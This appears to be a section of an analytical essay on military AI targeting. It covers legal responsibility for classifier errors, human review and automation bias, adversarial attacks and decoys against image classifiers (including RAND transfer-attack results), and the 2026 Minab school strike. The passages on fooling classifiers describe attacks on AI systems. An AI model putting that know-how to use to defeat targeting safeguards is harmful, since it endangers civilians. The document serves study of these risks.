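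Pacholska makes a similar argument using the example of villagers who flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and approach a military base. An automated defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries, who wrongly confirm the threat, and then orders an attack. Pacholska sees no breach if no other precaution was feasible, and she thinks it makes no legal difference whether the false information came from a machine or a sentry. In the other version, the system fires without such a check. She finds a breach in that case and holds the state responsible because its commander chose to use the system.

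An alien error can still count against the commander, because one look at the picture may be enough to expose it. A commander who had the picture on the screen and time to look could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution. One who received only the word "launcher" has a better case, but its strength depends on what the commander knew about the classifier. An operator who saw only the high confidence that the experimental Air Force program reported might reasonably have trusted it. An officer who knew that the sensor had changed, and that nobody had tested the program on the new one, would have had much weaker grounds for doing so.

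Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) places the fault earlier, arguing that a force cannot comply with humanitarian law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand. If "sufficiently" means being able to explain every label, few neural networks would qualify, and human crews would not qualify either. If it means knowing the error rates under the conditions of use, a force could meet the standard by testing, although the tests would not cover every disguise an enemy might use.

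Pacholska's argument concerns the responsibility of states, and she accepts that some military AI may make it harder to hold individuals responsible. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) think that AI makes individual accountability harder because nominal human control can hide how little the human decides. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* raises a similar concern about a US inquiry that reportedly blamed human error rather than technology. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would hold people responsible regardless of fault. They instead propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" of the people in charge, who could include developers and procurement officers as well as commanders. They would also extend liability to anyone who knowingly relies on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes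 more likely.

The word "knowingly" makes the explanation of an error legally important. A commander may reasonably rely on the classifier in winter before anyone has traced a wrong attack to snow. Once engineers have found the cause and warned the classifier's users, a second attack based on the same error is much harder to excuse. This could discourage a force from investigating, since people who never learn the cause can keep claiming they did not know.

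A duty on states would reduce that incentive. Hathaway, in proposals she wrote without Khan, argues that prosecuting more individuals will not prevent errors that come from faulty systems, and that the law should stress a state's obligation to correct those systems. Hathaway and Khan leave open whether that obligation includes a legal duty to detect and fix the errors of military AI. If it does, a military would need to keep the images and software versions needed to replay them.

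## Whether machine errors are harder to guard against

A force can stop a wrong label from leading to an attack even if it cannot predict or explain the error. The usual safeguard is a second observer, who helps most when the two tend to err on different inputs. A human reviewer should therefore catch a classifier's alien errors more easily than its humanlike ones, but how much more easily depends on what the reviewer sees.

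### What a second look is worth

Suppose a classifier and a human reviewer each mislabel 10% of images. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of images. Now suppose their error consistency, which measures how much their errors overlap beyond chance, is 0.5. Exactly one of them is then wrong on 9% of images. Because their error rates are equal, each is wrong alone on 4.5%, so both are wrong on the remaining 5.5% of the 10% that each mislabels.

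A reviewer who sees only the machine's label has nothing to compare it with. If the machine mislabels 10% of images and such a reviewer accepts 70% of the wrong labels, 7% of all images will keep a wrong label after review.

| How the reviewer works | Share of the classifier's errors that pass | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the image and never errs where the classifier does | 0% | 0% |
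| Sees the image, with unrelated errors | 10% | 1% |
| Sees the image, with an error consistency of 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Sees only the label and accepts 70% of wrong ones | 70% | 7% |

The figures for reviewers who see the image are upper limits, because a reviewer who mistakes a lorry for a bus will still dispute the label "launcher". However, someone has to settle each dispute, and unrelated errors produce more of them. The reviewer and the classifier disagree on 18% of images when their errors are unrelated, compared with 9% at an error consistency of 0.5.

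A reviewer can also raise the error rate. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of images, and its reviewer accepts 70% of the wrong labels and rejects 5% of the correct ones. The accepted wrong labels leave errors on 7% of images, and the rejected correct labels add errors on another 4.5%, for a total of 11.5%.

In *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured the benefit of combining different observers. People and image networks sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, with a confidence level for each answer. A statistical model then used the confidence levels to combine the answers. A person combined with a network did better than two people or two networks. This held even when one partner was less accurate than the other, as long as the gap stayed within a limit that depended on how closely the person's and the network's confidence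 scores were correlated.

That result supports using a mixed team, but the people in the experiment answered without seeing the network's answer, and a program combined the answers. An operator who reads a label on a screen and decides whether to accept it is doing a different task.

### What the reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs independent evidence, time to examine it, and a visible sign in that evidence that the label is wrong. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado had only a missile symbol on a screen and about a minute to decide.

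Reviewers may also see only some of a classifier's decisions. The RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a hypothetical force that collects far more images than its staff can examine. Software searches the images for a valuable target, and people check only what it reports. A person may notice if the software reports a lorry as a launcher, but if it mistakes a launcher for a lorry, nobody looks at the picture, however obvious the mistake would be.

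In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue for keeping people in control as a "fail-safe". They write that the slight changes that fool a network would never make a human operator mistake a bus for an ostrich. They add that weapons that outperformed soldiers on average could still make disastrous errors that a person would have prevented.

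The argument holds for an operator who sees the bus. But a military classifier is unlikely to have "ostrich" among its labels. It might call the bus a troop carrier, which sounds sensible to anyone who has not seen the picture. An alien error is absurd because the label does not match the picture, and a reviewer who receives only the label cannot see the mismatch.

An enemy can also attack the information the reviewer relies on. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The program still labelled it "truck", but the explanation it produced was now based only on the cloudy sky. A reviewer who trusted that explanation might have rejected a correct label. An alteration that produced a sensible explanation for a wrong label would be more dangerous.

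Some systems have to act faster than people can. Amoroso and colleagues report little objection to purely defensive weapons such as Israel's Iron Dome, which fire at incoming objects and can protect inhabited areas. But these weapons still depend on identifying the object correctly. The Patriot, also a defensive system aimed at missiles, killed two airmen.

### How readily people accept the machine's answer

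Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, the participants' self-confidence, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

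A short course on AI might therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at checking. This is only a possibility, because the researchers measured what people already knew about AI rather than teaching them. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and the task did not test whether they would accept a label that plainly contradicted a picture. The 70% in the earlier calculation is therefore an assumption that this experiment cannot replace with a measured figure.

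People sometimes catch a machine's error at the last moment. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN report, based on unnamed sources, on an incident during the 2026 war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered details of a ship's cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The resulting assessment said the ship was carrying components linked to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report.

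Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake by tracing the claim back to its source. Until then, the official format had probably made the claim look as if people had checked it.

### Copies and second classifiers

A force with too few people to review the classifier's labels might use a second classifier instead. An identical copy would catch none of the original's errors, because it gives the same picture the same label. Its error consistency with the original is 1, and both the copy and a vote among a hundred copies would be wrong on the same 10% of images as the original.

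Using copies of one classifier also changes how errors spread through a force. If 100 crews see the same decoy and each independently has a 10% chance of falling for it, about ten will probably be fooled. If 100 identical classifiers receive the same picture of the decoy, either all of them fail or none does. Copies can help if they receive different inputs, such as pictures from drones on opposite sides of a vehicle.

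A different classifier guards against errors better than a copy does, but perhaps not by much against an attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple network that labelled 73% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They then attacked it, simulating attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's weights | 8% |
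| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who didn't know the target network's design or training data trained a stand-in network on other pictures, found changes that fooled it, and used them on the target. These changes worked almost as well as ones made with full knowledge of the target. When the researchers blurred the stand-in's training pictures to imitate an enemy with different sensors, the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. So two networks that different people trained on different pictures can still be fooled by the same changes. The networks were small, the attack altered pixels directly, and the researchers warn that results will vary from case to case.

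They also considered keeping spare models to replace one that an enemy had stolen. A force would split its training data into several parts and train a separate model on each. They found that this generally did more harm than good, because each model learned from less data and was easier to fool.

### Other sensors and ordinary concealment

Using different kinds of sensor is a more promising way to get independent evidence. Paint that confuses a camera may leave the radar echo unchanged, and it does not affect radio signals. Zhang and colleagues judge that combining sensors, sampling rates and image resolutions can further reduce the risk from adversarial attacks.

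The benefit depends on the rule for combining the results. Suppose a force has three sensors with unrelated errors. Each wrongly reports 10% of lorries as launchers and misses 10% of real launchers.

| Rule for reporting a launcher | Lorries wrongly reported | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports it | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| At least two report it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three report it | 0.1% | 27.1% |

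A force that fears hidden launchers will be drawn to the rule that accepts a report from any one sensor, but that rule misidentifies the most lorries as launchers. Requiring all three sensors to agree reduces these errors but misses many launchers. The sensors' errors may also be related. A good decoy can match a launcher's shape, heat and radar echo. If launchers stood on the same kind of ground in both the camera and radar training images, both classifiers may have learned to identify launchers by the ground.

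Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. An enemy usually cannot insert noise into a distant sensor, so it has to change the object itself with paint, stickers or reflective surfaces. The enemy also needs to know a lot about the classifier. Ordinary concealment is often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

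RAND published that judgement in 2022, and the study's count of research papers stops in 2020. Russia's tyres have since given it some support, because they are cheap, visible and need no knowledge of any particular network. Other evidence suggests that physical attacks can be cheap too. Amoroso and colleagues describe researchers who used an inexpensive projector, a camera and a computer to change the light on a stop sign so that an AI system read it as a 30 mph limit. This does not overturn RAND's judgement, because a road sign seen from a car is much easier to manipulate than an airfield seen from a drone.

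Zhang and colleagues examined only attempts to hide an object and left decoys for later work, which is a more important limit for anyone worried about attacks on the wrong target. Their reassuring findings therefore apply to missed launchers and have little bearing on lorries that a classifier labels as launchers.

They also stress fast recovery, because both sides in a war will keep finding weaknesses. They write that noticing an attack may depend on luck and occasional spot checks, and that developing a remedy takes days to weeks, installing new software hours, and retraining personnel weeks. They say updating a model against one known attack is "often trivial". Moore's complaint about spending six months on tyres suggests otherwise, although the American team supporting Ukraine sometimes had models retrained overnight. Adversarial training beforehand offers little protection against disguises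 unlike the changes used in training.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

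Reported death tolls differ. Iranian officials gave a toll of at least 175, according to The New York Times (2026), while Just Security gives at least 165. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites reporting by Drop Site News that at least 156 people died, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Just Security describes three missiles, while the Hindustan Times relays a Bloomberg investigation, based on unnamed officials, that describes two.

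The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reuters found, as Air Force Times reported, that the school also had its own website and was active on social media.

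The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong too. It was the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, and verified video shows one hitting the neighbouring base. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The American network NPR said it had confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible (WBOI). In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although an unnamed official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

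### What unnamed officials say went wrong

The explanation of how the school became a target comes almost entirely from people who spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry. They told The New York Times in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied a code marking the building as a military target. Officers at US Central Command then used the outdated data to set the missiles' coordinates.

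An analyst had reportedly noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record.

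The Decoder also cites a report that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play area already existed. The outdated label would then explain the error better than the age of the images, because the images contained evidence against the label.

Commanders had an optional procedure for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether they used it. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that staff had only days for assessment work that normally takes much longer. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the site.

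Maven's role is the most disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI and expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to the Hindustan Times, Palantir, which makes the system, replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it. The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

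The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN account that complicates the claim about Maven. According to CNN, built-in alerts prompted staff to recheck old intelligence, but staff ignored them to save time. Both accounts could be true, since an alert can flag a record as old without showing that it is wrong. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. If many of the records for Iran were also old, alerts about age would have done little to help staff find the one school.

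### Human error or machine error

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistaken strike on a school in Iran, and described it as a common human error in wartime. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. He argued that AI probably would not have made this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

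Two former officials who were not part of the inquiry also blamed the targeting process. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the attack was a failure of basic targeting standards. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

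The early view and Bloomberg's later findings are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and reliance on Maven may help explain why nobody caught the mistake. Just Security adds that if Maven took in the old code without checking it, the software may have given an existing error undeserved credibility.

It is unclear whether software also proposed the school as a target. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets. The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Albergotti thinks the compound was probably already on a list the military had built up over decades.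 More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target, but no published finding has answered them.

Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a July letter asking why the school stayed on the target list for years after the analyst's warning. In October, The Straits Times reported that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the inquiry's report at least until after the midterm elections, although other officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. By then, a UN fact-finding mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In late November, the newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (Banner & Backbone, 2026) cited legal scholars who wrote that the United States had still not acknowledged the strike.

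### Why many reviewers missed it

On the available evidence, the error at Minab was context-driven. Reviewers believed a label that had once been true, and most people given the same file and as little time might have accepted it too. No reporting suggests that an image classifier misclassified the playground as a naval base.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reportedly reviewed the target, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If they all relied on the same record, their agreement was little better evidence than one person's judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten targets on a list of 1,000 have a dangerously outdated label. Five reviewers who rely on the record will pass all ten, while a single reviewer who compares each site with a current image and catches nine out of ten such errors will pass only one.

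The military had software that could compare images of a site from different dates. Albergotti explains that reviewers would normally request this computer vision check if they noticed something odd in the last day or two before an attack. It is unclear whether anyone requested one at Minab. The procedure relied on someone first becoming suspicious, and people who trusted the record had little reason to. A program that automatically compared images of every target would not have needed that suspicion, though someone would still have had to examine the changes it found.

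Such a program would make its own errors. It might report a new car park as urgently as a new playground, and a vision-language model that received the words "naval facility" along with the picture might base its answer on those words rather than on the picture. Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the mistake is plausible but untested.

This kind of failure predates AI targeting. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. At Minab, on a day with more than 1,000 targets, some staff reportedly made a similar assumption about software.

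After the attack on the school, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to Bloomberg's source. Some targeting experts also want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. At Minab, a tool that checked only the targeting database would have found the same false label, but one that also searched current images, maps and websites could have found the school.
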